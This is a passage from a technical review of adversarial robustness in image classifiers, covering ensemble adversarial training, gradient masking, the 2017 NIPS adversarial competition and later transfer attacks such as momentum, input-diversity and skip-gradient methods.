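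Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a copy of a network every 100 updates. Between two successive copies, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44 to 11 percent, while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 percent. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's, which is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are perpendicular, fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

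Pan then tested whether the training loss differs between the two kinds of solution. A running average of the network's recent parameters had stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan moved in a straight line from these averaged parameters to the collapsed ones, generating new attacks at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5 percent of its usual level along the whole path, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69 to 77 percent of its starting value. Minimising the training loss therefore did almost nothing to move the network back towards the robust solution, as Tramèr and colleagues' account of the degenerate minimum would predict.

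Researchers agree less about what drives the network there. Pan describes a random drift that the loss does not correct, whereas *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack. In this account, single-step changes contain a faint pattern for each class, and the network learns to respond to it as it would to a planted trigger. Further training on clean images temporarily restored some robustness, but the collapse tended to recur. This explanation is close to label leaking, and a network could plausibly both recognise the attack's pattern and produce a misleading gradient.

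### Testing a defence with other attacks

Adversarial training minimises a network's loss under one particular attack, and the network can lower that loss by making the attack produce weaker examples. Testing with the same attack measures only how well the network has met its training objective. Tramèr and colleagues therefore advised researchers to test every defence with transferred examples as well as white-box ones. To address the problem in training, they generated some of the adversarial examples on other networks, whose gradients the network being trained cannot influence.

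Comparing white-box and transferred attacks has become a standard check for gradient masking. According to *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, the primary signature of masking (also called obfuscated gradients) is that transferred examples succeed more than white-box attacks. Its detector showed the opposite pattern, with serious damage from white-box attacks and almost none from transferred ones. But poor transfer alone is weak evidence against masking, because the surrogate may have been a poor match for the detector.

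Researchers can also use a gradient-free attack, which estimates the slope from the model's outputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares such an attack with PGD and reports signs of gradient masking in only one type of model, because PGD was stronger on all the others. For most models, however, the gradient-free attack used only 16 samples per estimate, which is very few for an image with hundreds of pixels, so its weaker results are only limited evidence against gradient masking.

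Even an iterative attack can make a network look more robust than it is if the attack is too weak. While Pan's network was collapsing, its accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86 percent. That result alone would have suggested that the network was becoming more robust, although the ten-step version was defeating it on most images.

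## Tramèr et al. (2017): ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate minimum arises because the network being trained also supplies the gradient for the attack. Training on a stronger iterative attack could prevent this minimum but would take much more computation. Baluja and Fischer had suggested training a second network to generate the adversarial examples, but Tramèr and colleagues expected this to need careful tuning, since either network might become too strong for the other. They instead generated some of the examples using other, already trained networks.

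Adversarial examples often transfer, so a change that raises the loss of one of these fixed networks will often raise the new network's loss too, which makes it a rough substitute for the worst-case change in the min-max objective. The new network cannot weaken these examples by distorting its own gradient, so it can lower its loss on them only by classifying them better.

### One batch of training

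The developer first collects a few networks trained on ordinary images. Each training update then has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of 16 images with their correct labels.
2. Pick a source at random from among the current network and the fixed ones.
3. For half of the images, make Step-LL examples using the source's gradient.
4. Replace those eight images with the attacked versions, keeping the correct labels.
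5. Update the current network on the mixed batch, leaving the fixed networks as they are.

With two fixed networks, about a third of the batches attack the current network. With three, about a quarter do.

A fixed network's gradient at a given image never changes, so the developer can compute it once and store it. Only the batches that attack the current network then need extra gradient computations. With two fixed networks, a batch of 16 images needs an average of 16 + 8/3, or about 18.7, gradient computations, compared with 24 for ordinary single-step adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues did not store the gradients. They kept all the networks in memory, so they had to reduce the batch on each machine to 16 images, half the 32 that Kurakin and colleagues had used.

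Training also took longer to converge. Kurakin's adversarially trained Inception v3 needed 187 passes through the data, while the ensemble versions needed 280. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the harder examples and the smaller batches. Even with stored gradients, the longer run would have taken about 17 percent more gradient computations in total. The difference was smaller for the larger Inception ResNet v2, which took 175 passes compared with about 160 for ordinary training.

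### A guarantee against similar attackers

Tramèr and colleagues supported the method with a result from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on data from some sources and used on data from another. Here, each source Aᵢ consists of images attacked through one of k fixed networks, and the target A* consists of the images that a future attacker will submit. With probability at least 1 − q, every network h that the developer might train satisfies

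|R(h, A*) − R̂(h, A_train)| ≤ disc(A_train, A*) + 2R_N + O(√(ln(1/q)/N)).

R̂ is the network's average loss on the N attacked training examples, and R is its average loss against the future attacker. R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the available networks could fit random labels. This term and the last one shrink as N grows, but the first term, the discrepancy, does not:

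disc(A_train, A*) = the average over i of [ max over h₁, h₂ of |P(h₁ and h₂ agree on Aᵢ) − P(h₁ and h₂ agree on A*)| ].

The discrepancy measures how differently the old and new attacks affect the available networks. If two networks give the same answer on 95 percent of the images from every training attack, but on only 60 percent of the future attacker's images, the discrepancy is at least 0.35. When the loss is the error rate, a network with 10 percent error in training could then have 45 percent error against the new attacker without violating the bound.

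Tramèr and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as covering future attackers who are not much stronger, on average, than those used in training. The developer can't check this condition in advance, because the attacker chooses A* later. The bound can also be weak because the discrepancy is a maximum over pairs of networks. A flexible enough family may contain two networks that agree on nearly all the training attacks and disagree on nearly all the new ones. The discrepancy is then close to 1, and the bound guarantees almost nothing. Tramèr and colleagues did not estimate the discrepancy for their own networks, and they relied on experiments to measure robustness on ImageNet.

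### The ImageNet experiment

They trained three networks with this method:

| Network trained | Fixed networks used as sources |
|---|---|
| Inception v3, two sources | Inception v3, ResNet v2 with 50 layers |
| Inception v3, three sources | the same two and Inception ResNet v2 |
| Inception ResNet v2, two sources | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 |

A network might learn to recognise changes made on its particular source networks and remain vulnerable to others. Tramèr and colleagues therefore tested with three networks that had played no part in training: Inception v4, ResNet v1 with 50 layers and ResNet v2 with 101 layers. They ran five attacks (Step-LL, Step-LL with a random first step, FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD) on each of these networks and on all three together, giving 20 transferred attacks.

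The table gives top-1 error in percent. The attacks use ε = 16/256 and 10,000 test images. The last column shows the error under the most successful of the 20 transferred attacks.

| Network and training | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
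| Inception v3, ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

After ensemble adversarial training with two fixed networks, the worst transferred attack raised the error of Inception v3 by 10.4 points, compared with 18.8 points after ordinary adversarial training. The rise for Inception ResNet v2 was 6.8 points. Both Inception models became slightly less accurate on unmodified images.

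Adding a third fixed network reduced the worst transferred error by only 0.6 points but raised the white-box Step-LL error by 13.3 points. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that a greater variety of sources added little. They attributed the higher white-box error to the smaller share of training examples generated from the network itself.

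That error may also have risen because the network's gradient had become more informative. On Inception v3, a single-step attack reached 19 percent of the highest loss found with standard training, but only 7 percent with adversarial training. With ensemble adversarial training, it reached 13 percent when two fixed networks were used and 18 percent when three were used. On Inception ResNet v2, the share fell from 17 to 8 percent with adversarial training and was 14 percent with the ensemble method. Gradient masking had therefore decreased, but not disappeared in every case. Two gradient steps were also again a stronger attack than a random step followed by one gradient step.

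The networks remained vulnerable to white-box attacks despite their more informative gradients. Iterative Step-LL and the random-step attack still caused about as many errors as they had on Kurakin's network. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker who does not know the parameters could also exploit this weakness by estimating the gradient from the target's confidence scores.

The held-out networks were also closely related to the sources, since two were ResNets and the third was the next version of Inception. Plain FGSM produced the most successful transferred attacks because iterative examples transferred poorly. Attacking all three held-out networks together was no more effective than attacking them individually. Later attacks transferred much better, and Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that these attacks greatly reduced their networks' accuracy.

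### Counting adversarial directions

Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how much of the space around an image was adversarial by counting the mutually perpendicular changes that fooled the network. They constructed these changes by extending the ℓ2 method from *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* to an ℓ∞ budget.

Splitting the pixels at random into four equal groups gives four directions. Each direction opposes the sign of the gradient in a different group and follows it in the other three. Any two are perpendicular, because they agree on half the pixels and disagree on the other half. If the loss is roughly linear, each raises it by about half as much as FGSM does (3/4 − 1/4). In general, each of k directions has 1/√k of the effect of FGSM, and Tramèr and colleagues proved that no construction can do better. With 100 directions, the largest number they tried, each follows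 the gradient's sign at 55 percent of the pixels and has a tenth of the effect of FGSM.

Tramèr et al. searched for adversarial directions around 500 correctly classified images. On the standard Inception v3, 30 percent of the images had more than 50. On the adversarially trained version, with ε at 10 or 16 brightness steps, the search found none for about 80 percent of images, but at least 90 for most of the rest. After ensemble training, only a small fraction of images had many adversarial directions.

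Finding no adversarial directions is weak evidence of safety because the search relies on the gradient at the image, which was misleading on the adversarially trained network. The low count after ensemble training is more convincing because gradient masking had decreased, but the search still covers only directions aligned with the gradient.

### Results on MNIST

On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained two versions of each of four network designs, using FGSM with ε = 0.3. One version used a single fixed network of the same design, and the other used three fixed networks of different designs. The table shows the error rate (%) under the most successful of 12 attacks transferred from newly trained networks.

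| Design | Adversarial training | One fixed network | Three fixed networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 10.8 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| B, convolutional with input dropout | 8.9 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| C, convolutional with pooling | 29.3 | 17.2 | 14.5 |
| D, fully connected | 32.5 | 38.6 | 29.8 |

Designs A and C gained most of their protection from the first fixed network, as the ImageNet results would suggest. Having a variety of fixed networks mattered more for design D, whose average error over the 12 attacks rose from 23.5 to 28.0 percent with one fixed network but fell to 15.6 percent with three. Tramèr and colleagues had found design D to be close to linear, which made it less prone to gradient masking.

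Design B had little to gain because it already used input dropout, which deletes random pixels during training. Deleting pixels varies the adversarial examples much as changing the source model does. Earlier work had found that input dropout significantly reduces accuracy on ImageNet, so Tramèr and colleagues did not use it there.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried training design A on its own random-step attack, without any fixed networks. It became more than 90 percent accurate against that attack but only 18.0 percent against PGD with 20 steps. A random step could not replace the fixed networks, at least with the step sizes they used. Wong and colleagues later improved those step sizes.

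MNIST is an unusually easy test for an ℓ∞ defence. More than 80 percent of the pixels in an average digit are completely black or white, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves a pixel past the halfway point between the two. Tramèr and colleagues rounded every pixel to black or white before giving the image to an ordinary network, and the error under a white-box iterative attack was at most 11.4 percent. No comparably simple fix is known for ImageNet photographs.

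### Several networks that answer together

Ensemble adversarial training produces one network, and the developer can discard the other networks used in training. Other defences keep several networks and combine their predictions. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) averaged the predictions of two CIFAR-10 networks and trained the pair as a single model, using a seven-step attack on the average. They then tested the model with 500 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255.

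| Defence | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Two networks, ordinary training | 2% |
| One network, adversarial training | 44% |
| One wider network with as many parameters as two | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 52% |

Averaging alone gave almost no protection, because an attacker can follow the gradient of the average. Training the pair together worked better than training them separately or using one larger network. In a version with four networks, the members were 49 to 79 percent accurate on unmodified images, but the group was 87.6 percent accurate. Under the strongest attack, the group was 49.7 percent accurate, compared with 43.9 percent for its best member. Grefenstette and colleagues suggested that each network might be more confident on the images where it is robust, and so carry more weight there,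 but they did not test this.

The work of Grefenstette and colleagues differs from that of Tramèr and colleagues mainly in its white-box test. Grefenstette and colleagues accepted the extra computation of running an iterative attack at every update, and got some robustness to attackers who know the parameters. They also checked for gradient masking by removing the step that turns each network's scores into probabilities before averaging. This hardly changed accuracy under attack, which was 48.7 percent.

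Combining models can cause gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) examines randomised ensembles, in which a randomly chosen member makes each prediction. When the members were different enough, standard PGD often failed because a gradient from one member was of little use against the next. AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks, reduced accuracy to slightly below the members' average robust accuracy, so the ensembles had seemed more robust than their members only because PGD was a weak attack against them.

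A more elaborate defence, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's "Ensemble everything everywhere" (2024), gives one network noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. The combining rule, CrossMax, rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest score for each class. This is meant to force an attacker to fool several layers at once. Without any adversarial training, the network was 61.8 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

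In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) built an attack specifically for this design. They replaced CrossMax with a simple average, made adversarial examples on the altered network, and transferred them to the original. They also averaged the gradient over many random copies of the image and used more steps and a different loss. The table shows how accuracy fell with each addition at ε = 8/255.

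| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| with CrossMax replaced by an average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| with gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| with more steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a simplified copy instead of the defended network. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same sign of gradient masking on Inception v3. The tests used only 100 images, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. Fort discovered a bug in the first version of the evaluation that allowed perturbations larger than the budget, and the table gives the corrected figures. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported somewhat higher robustness for larger, adversarially trained versions, but had not released those models for others to attack.

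Such failures are typical of defences that do not use adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) states that adversarial training is still robust in practice, but that it scales poorly to larger models, does not protect against other kinds of attack, and lowers clean accuracy.

### Detectors that face several attacks

Attackers of security software can also choose among many methods as well as many surrogates. Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, tested 12 detectors of malware, spam and network intrusions against 15 attacks. They trained some detectors on a mixture of attack methods, either averaging the loss over the methods or using whichever method raised the loss most. An adaptive attacker then searched for the most damaging combination of methods.

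On a network intrusion dataset, the two strategies blocked only 4.91 and 3.88 percent of the adaptive attacker's examples, although they had blocked more than 98 percent of the examples from five of the six individual attacks. The failure was due to the other attack, which makes large changes to a few influential features. Zhang, Liu and Dong proposed searching for training weights that let the detector resist all six attacks at once. Their version blocked 98.19 percent on this dataset and between 82 and 91 percent on three others.

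That result is weaker than it looks, because the adaptive attack did exactly as well as the best of the six individual attacks on all four datasets. In effect, the attacker chose the best method from a list the defender had trained on. A new kind of attack might still succeed, as the new code fragments did against McFadden and colleagues' Android detectors.

Zhang, Liu and Dong also trained detectors on examples transferred from surrogates, which is closer to what Tramèr and colleagues did. The detectors blocked 80 percent of transferred attacks on average when the surrogate was one neural network, and more than 95 percent when it was an ensemble of neural networks.

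### Training only on public models

The closest successor to ensemble adversarial training uses no adversarial examples made on the network being trained. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, assumed an attacker who downloads public models, attacks them with known methods and submits the resulting images to the target, but cannot train a surrogate model or make many queries. They trained each network on PGD examples from three or four public models and tested it against 264 transferred attacks, made with 11 methods on 24 models. Each cell below gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under the most successful transferred attack, in percent.

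| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 / 0.0 | 81.5 / 0.0 | 80.4 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial training against white-box attacks (most robust public model) | 85.3 / 68.8 | 68.8 / 32.8 | 63.0 / 36.2 |
| TRS ensemble with adversarial training | 86.9 / 66.7 | 63.9 / 39.1 | not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1 / 88.6 | 76.2 / 50.8 | 78.6 / 63.0 |

TRS trains several networks to have different weaknesses, so that an attack on one may fail on another. DVERGE, a similar method, reached 59.6 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. PubDef was more accurate than either, with and without an attack, and needed only one network.

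The choice of sources mattered more than their number. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted public models into four groups by how their developers had trained them: normally, adversarially with an ℓ∞ budget, adversarially with an ℓ2 budget, or to resist blurring and other corruption. On CIFAR-10, they used one source from each group. Omitting the ℓ2 source lowered accuracy under attack by 28.5 points, and omitting the corruption source lowered it by 31.7. Using 8, 12 or all 24 models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered accuracy on clean images by about one point. The fixed networks that Tramèr and colleagues used on ImageNet had all been trained normally, which may be why their third source added so little.

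The attacks had much in common. PubDef trained on at most four of the 264, yet on CIFAR-10 its accuracy under the worst attack was only 1.7 points lower than under the worst of those four. The gap was 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. This is the favourable case in the domain-adaptation bound, where future attacks resemble the training ones. Attacks made on several public models at once were no stronger, though Sitawarin and colleagues did not try the most sophisticated versions.

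They also saved computation by making all the adversarial examples before training. They estimated that 50 passes through the data would take 26 units of time, compared with 50 for ordinary adversarial training against PGD.

PubDef does not protect against attacks outside its assumptions. White-box PGD reduced its accuracy to zero, and an attack with 1,000 queries reduced it to 8.8 percent on CIFAR-10. Adding random noise to each input raised accuracy under the query attack to 79.8 percent, but lowered clean accuracy from 96.1 to 88.9 percent. An attacker could also train a private surrogate, perhaps on images labelled by the target model, as Papernot and colleagues had done. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that this might bypass the defence.

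## The 2017 competition and the stronger transfer attacks that followed

Tramèr and colleagues tested their networks against 20 transferred attacks that they had chosen themselves. In 2017, a competition at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested their most robust network against attacks that other teams had written to win. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Google Brain organised the event because researchers who test their own defence may overlook the attack that defeats it.

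### Rules and scoring

Teams could enter three tracks, submitting an untargeted attack that alters images to cause any wrong answer, a targeted attack that aims for a particular wrong class, or a defence, which is a classifier meant to resist both. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images and passed the results to every defence. An attack had 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images, and an ℓ∞ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness steps, drawn at random for each batch. Attackers could not query the defences, so against an unknown model they had to rely on transfer.

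The organisers ranked each defence d by its average accuracy:

score(d) = the average over all attacks a of [ the share of images that d classifies correctly after a has altered them ].

After the competition, the organisers also computed a worst-case score for each defence, which replaces the average over attacks with the minimum. The average predicts how a defence would do against an attack picked at random from the entries, while the minimum shows how it would do against someone who knows which entry works best on it. The minimum is closer to a real threat, since a real attacker would try to find the attack that works best.

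A defence's average and worst-case scores can differ greatly. The raw scores imply that 145 attacks counted towards the defence ranking, so an attack that fooled a defence on every image would lower its average by at most 0.7 percentage points. Many of the attacks were also targeted, which Kurakin and colleagues describe as much weaker.

### From first place to fifty-sixth

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first development round. According to Tramèr and colleagues, its accuracy averaged 95.3 percent, and the runner-up's averaged 89.9. The images were deliberately easy to classify. The organisers had collected new photographs, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand, which favours pictures that classifiers get right. Without an attack, the network was 97.9 percent accurate on these images, compared with 79.8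 percent on the ordinary ImageNet test images. The attacks in that round lowered its accuracy by only 2.6 points on average.

Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, so other teams could compute its gradient. The organisers ran it as a baseline in the final round, where it came 56th. The table compares its results with those of some of the defences that built on it or on similar networks.

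| Final rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denoiser in front of four networks | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding, then the released network | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 4 | Median filter, then several adversarially trained networks | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 24 | Random changes to the image, then the released network | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | The released network alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

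The baseline fell for two reasons, and these results do not show how much each contributed. The attacks had improved since August, and many no longer needed transfer to defeat this network. The winning untargeted attack, for instance, used the network as one of its eight surrogates.

The winning defence happened to have the same average that the released network had in the first round. It uses a denoiser, a neural network that estimates the adversarial change and subtracts it from the image. An ordinary denoiser learns to restore the original pixels, but small leftover errors can still mislead a classifier. This one learns to restore the classifier's internal features, by minimising

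‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁,

where x is the original image, x̂ is the cleaned one and f gives the outputs of a late layer. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) adds that the team trained it on 14 kinds of attack and averaged the outputs of four networks, two of them ensemble-trained. That worked against nearly all the submitted attacks and failed badly against at least one.

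Tramèr and colleagues say that defences using ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case. The table only partly supports this, since the released network had almost no worst-case accuracy by itself and the winner also used ensemble-trained networks. The random changes in the 24th-placed defence must have contributed a lot, probably because attackers who had the network's gradient could not predict what input the network would receive.

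One team won all three tracks. Its untargeted attack fooled the defences 78.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 34.6 percent for plain FGSM. The defence that best resisted the team's attack was fooled only 13.6 percent of the time. The team's targeted attack produced the chosen label 40.2 percent of the time. Every targeted attack had a worst-case score of zero, meaning at least one defence never gave the label the attack aimed for.

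### Momentum and random resizing

Kurakin's team had reported in 2016 that iterative attacks transfer poorly, and the winning attacks addressed this problem. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2018) compares it to overfitting. A plain iterative attack follows the steepest slope at every step and can end up at a point where one network's loss is high for reasons specific to that network.

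Their remedy is to step along a running total of past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁, then xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α sign(gₜ₊₁).

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and μ sets how much of the old total the attack keeps. Dividing by the norm stops one step with a large gradient from outweighing the rest. With μ = 1, the value that worked best, the attack adds up all the gradients so far.

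Suppose the rescaled gradient for one pixel is +0.4, −0.1 and +0.3 on three successive steps. A plain attack brightens the pixel, darkens it and brightens it again, for a net change of one step. A momentum attack follows the running totals, which are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, so it brightens the pixel three times. Dong and colleagues confirmed that successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum. They also suggested, and did not rule out, that momentum attacks might transfer better simply because they reverse direction less and so use more of their perturbation budget, which gives the change a larger ℓ2 norm.

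Momentum raised the rate at which examples made on Inception v3 fooled an ordinary Inception v4 from 22.8 to 48.8 percent. Ensemble-trained networks were harder to fool. No single surrogate gave a success rate above 15.7 percent on the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2. Attacking six networks together raised this to 23.3 percent, compared with 9.9 percent without momentum. Attacks on six networks with momentum also fooled the two ensemble-trained versions of Inception v3 37.6 and 40.3 percent of the time. The six surrogates always included the other two ensemble-trained networks, so the attacker had access to defended models. Dong and colleagues combined the surrogates by averaging their raw class scores, which worked better than averaging probabilities or losses.

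Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, borrowed a cure for overfitting from ordinary training, where developers show a network randomly altered copies of each image. Their attack computes each gradient on an altered copy:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α sign(∇L(T(xₜ), y)), clipped to the budget.

With probability p, the function T enlarges the image to a random size and pads it with black pixels at random positions. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. A change that still fools a network at many sizes and positions is less likely to depend on the details of that one network. Raising p improved transfer but slightly weakened the attack on the surrogates. Xie's team had come second in the competition using the same operation as a defence.

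In the same kind of test, with six surrogates and a limit of 15 brightness steps, adding random resizing to momentum raised success on the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 from 15.8 to 39.4 percent. On the two versions of Inception v3, success rose from 22.8 to 44.6 percent and from 26.1 to 44.5 percent.

Xie and colleagues also report an average success rate of 73.0 percent against six models from the competition, but three of these were among the surrogates. Against the top three defences, the average was 51.4 percent, compared with 35.7 percent for momentum alone. The attack fooled the winning denoiser only 20.0 percent of the time.

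### Shifted images and skip connections

The denoiser lost most of its resistance a year later. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), Dong, Pang and colleagues mapped the image regions that different networks relied on most. Ordinary networks relied on similar regions, while defended networks relied on others. An attack tuned to an ordinary surrogate's regions may therefore miss the ones a defended target relies on.

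To make the attack less dependent on exact location, they looked for one change that raises the loss on many slightly shifted copies of the image:

maximise Σ wᵢⱼ L(Tᵢⱼ(x′), y), within the budget,

where Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and larger shifts get smaller weights wᵢⱼ. With shifts of up to seven pixels each way, every step would need 15 × 15 = 225 gradients. But convolutional networks respond in nearly the same way to an object that has moved a few pixels, so the gradients for the shifted copies are nearly the same too. The attacker can compute one gradient and average shifted copies of it:

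xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α sign(W ∗ ∇L(xₜ, y)).

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, and W is the grid of weights. The attack blurs the gradient before taking its sign. This adds almost no computation and makes the resulting changes look smoother.

Dong and colleagues attacked four ordinary networks together, using 1,000 images from the competition and changing each pixel value by at most 16 brightness steps. The table shows how often the altered images fooled the three ensemble-trained networks and the winning denoiser.

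| Attack | Inception v3, two sources | Inception v3, three sources | Inception ResNet v2 | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% | 4.9% |
| Momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% | 38.6% |
| Random resizing and padding | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% | 57.7% |
| Random resizing and padding, with shifts | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% | 82.6% |

The last attack had an average success rate of 82 percent against eight defences, including the top three from the competition, compared with 62 percent without the shifts. This time the attacker needed no defended surrogate, but the surrogates included ordinary versions of Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2. The ensemble-trained targets had the same architectures, which probably made transfer easier.

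Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, removed that advantage. They used surrogates with different architectures from the targets, and they changed how the gradient flows through the surrogate. In a ResNet, each block adds the result of its own computation to its input:

zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + fᵢ₊₁(zᵢ).

The first term is the skip connection, which carries the input past the block unchanged. When the attacker computes the gradient backwards through the network, each block multiplies it by 1 + f′, where the 1 comes from the skip connection and f′ is the slope of the block's own computation. Wu and colleagues reduce the second part and use

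1 + γf′, with γ between 0 and 1,

in every block. The rest of the iterative attack stays the same, and the adjustment takes no extra computation.

Suppose each block's slope is a single number, and three blocks in a row each have a slope of 1. The ordinary gradient is multiplied by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the route that uses only skip connections supplies 1 of the 8, or 12.5 percent. With γ = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the same route supplies 30 percent.

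Wu and colleagues believe that skip connections expose low-level features, which different networks are more likely to share. They had noticed that when the gradient bypassed the last two blocks of a small ResNet, the attack's success rate against a different network rose from 52.5 to 62.1 percent. Surrogates with more skip connections also tended to produce examples that transferred better. On DenseNets, which have many more skip connections, reducing γ below about 0.5 made transfer worse, presumably because the attack then ignored too much of what distinguishes the classes.

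They attacked two ResNets and a DenseNet together. Against the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, the skip method succeeded 51.2 percent of the time, averaging over shifts 66.2 percent, and the combination 77.8 percent. The combination fooled the two ensemble-trained versions of Inception v3 more often, 87.7 and 85.1 percent of the time.

### The amendment of April 2020

In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a note to their paper reporting that their most robust ImageNet model, the Inception ResNet v2, had only 22 percent accuracy against the attack by Wu and colleagues at ε = 16/255. Its accuracy had been 73 percent under the worst transferred attack in their original tests.

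The two figures come from different images. Tramèr and colleagues used 10,000 random test images, while Wu and colleagues used 5,000 that all their surrogates classified correctly. Those 5,000 were probably easier than average, so using them is unlikely to have exaggerated the fall. The 2019 attack with shifted images had already fooled the same model 78.0 percent of the time, so the result did not depend on one study.

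These results are consistent with the domain-adaptation bound, because the new attacks were much stronger than those used in training. An error of 27 percent is a reasonable proxy for the model's error on training attacks. The bound then allows an error of 78 percent against a new attacker only if the discrepancy between the old attacks and the new one is around 0.5, ignoring terms that shrink with more data. The original tests did not reveal so large a discrepancy, because FGSM, the strongest transferred attack among the 20, resembled the single-step attack used in training.

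Tramèr and colleagues maintain that their training still improves robustness to the newer attacks. The results of Wu and colleagues partly support this. The most successful attack they tried on each model fooled the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 88.3 percent of the time and the ensemble-trained version 77.8 percent, a gain of about 10 points, compared with 17 in the original tests.

The gain depended on the attack. Attacks using momentum alone fooled the ordinary network 76.5 percent of the time and the ensemble-trained one 39.3 percent. Attacks using averaging over shifts alone fooled the ensemble-trained network more often, 66.2 percent of the time compared with 56.8 percent for the ordinary one. Part of this reversal may come from the number of steps, since Wu and colleagues used 20 against defended networks and 10 against ordinary ones. But Dong and colleagues had designed the shifts specifically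 to get past defended networks, and an attacker who knows what kind of defence to expect can also choose an attack designed for it.

### Transfer attacks today

Many newer defences have done no better against attackers who prepare for them. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested nine defences published from 2018 onwards, though not ensemble adversarial training. Their strongest attacker trains a surrogate on the target's outputs, as Papernot and colleagues had done, but starts with some or all of the target's training images. Seven of the nine improved on an undefended network by less than 25 percentage points.

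Researchers have published so many transfer attacks that it is hard to tell which ones are improvements. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred and compared attacks of each type under the same conditions. For untargeted attacks, they usually used a single ResNet-50 surrogate, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. Some methods failed to beat older ones, which suggests that the original comparisons were unfair.

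For example, their results give the following average success rates over the 12 models other than the surrogate:

| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| Plain iterative FGSM | 21.7% |
| Single-step FGSM | 28.7% |
| Momentum | 33.1% |
| Three later gradient-based methods (I-FGS²M, VA-I-FGSM, AI-FGTM) | 25.7%, 26.7%, 31.0% |
| GRA, another later method | 65.4% |

The plain iterative attack fooled the denoiser that won the 2017 competition 5.9 percent of the time, and GRA fooled it 73.6 percent of the time. Against an adversarially trained network in the same test, GRA raised the rate much less, from 39.7 to 49.7 percent. The success rate counts every wrong answer, including mistakes the network would make on the unmodified image, so the 39.7 percent does not show that the plain attack worked well on that network.

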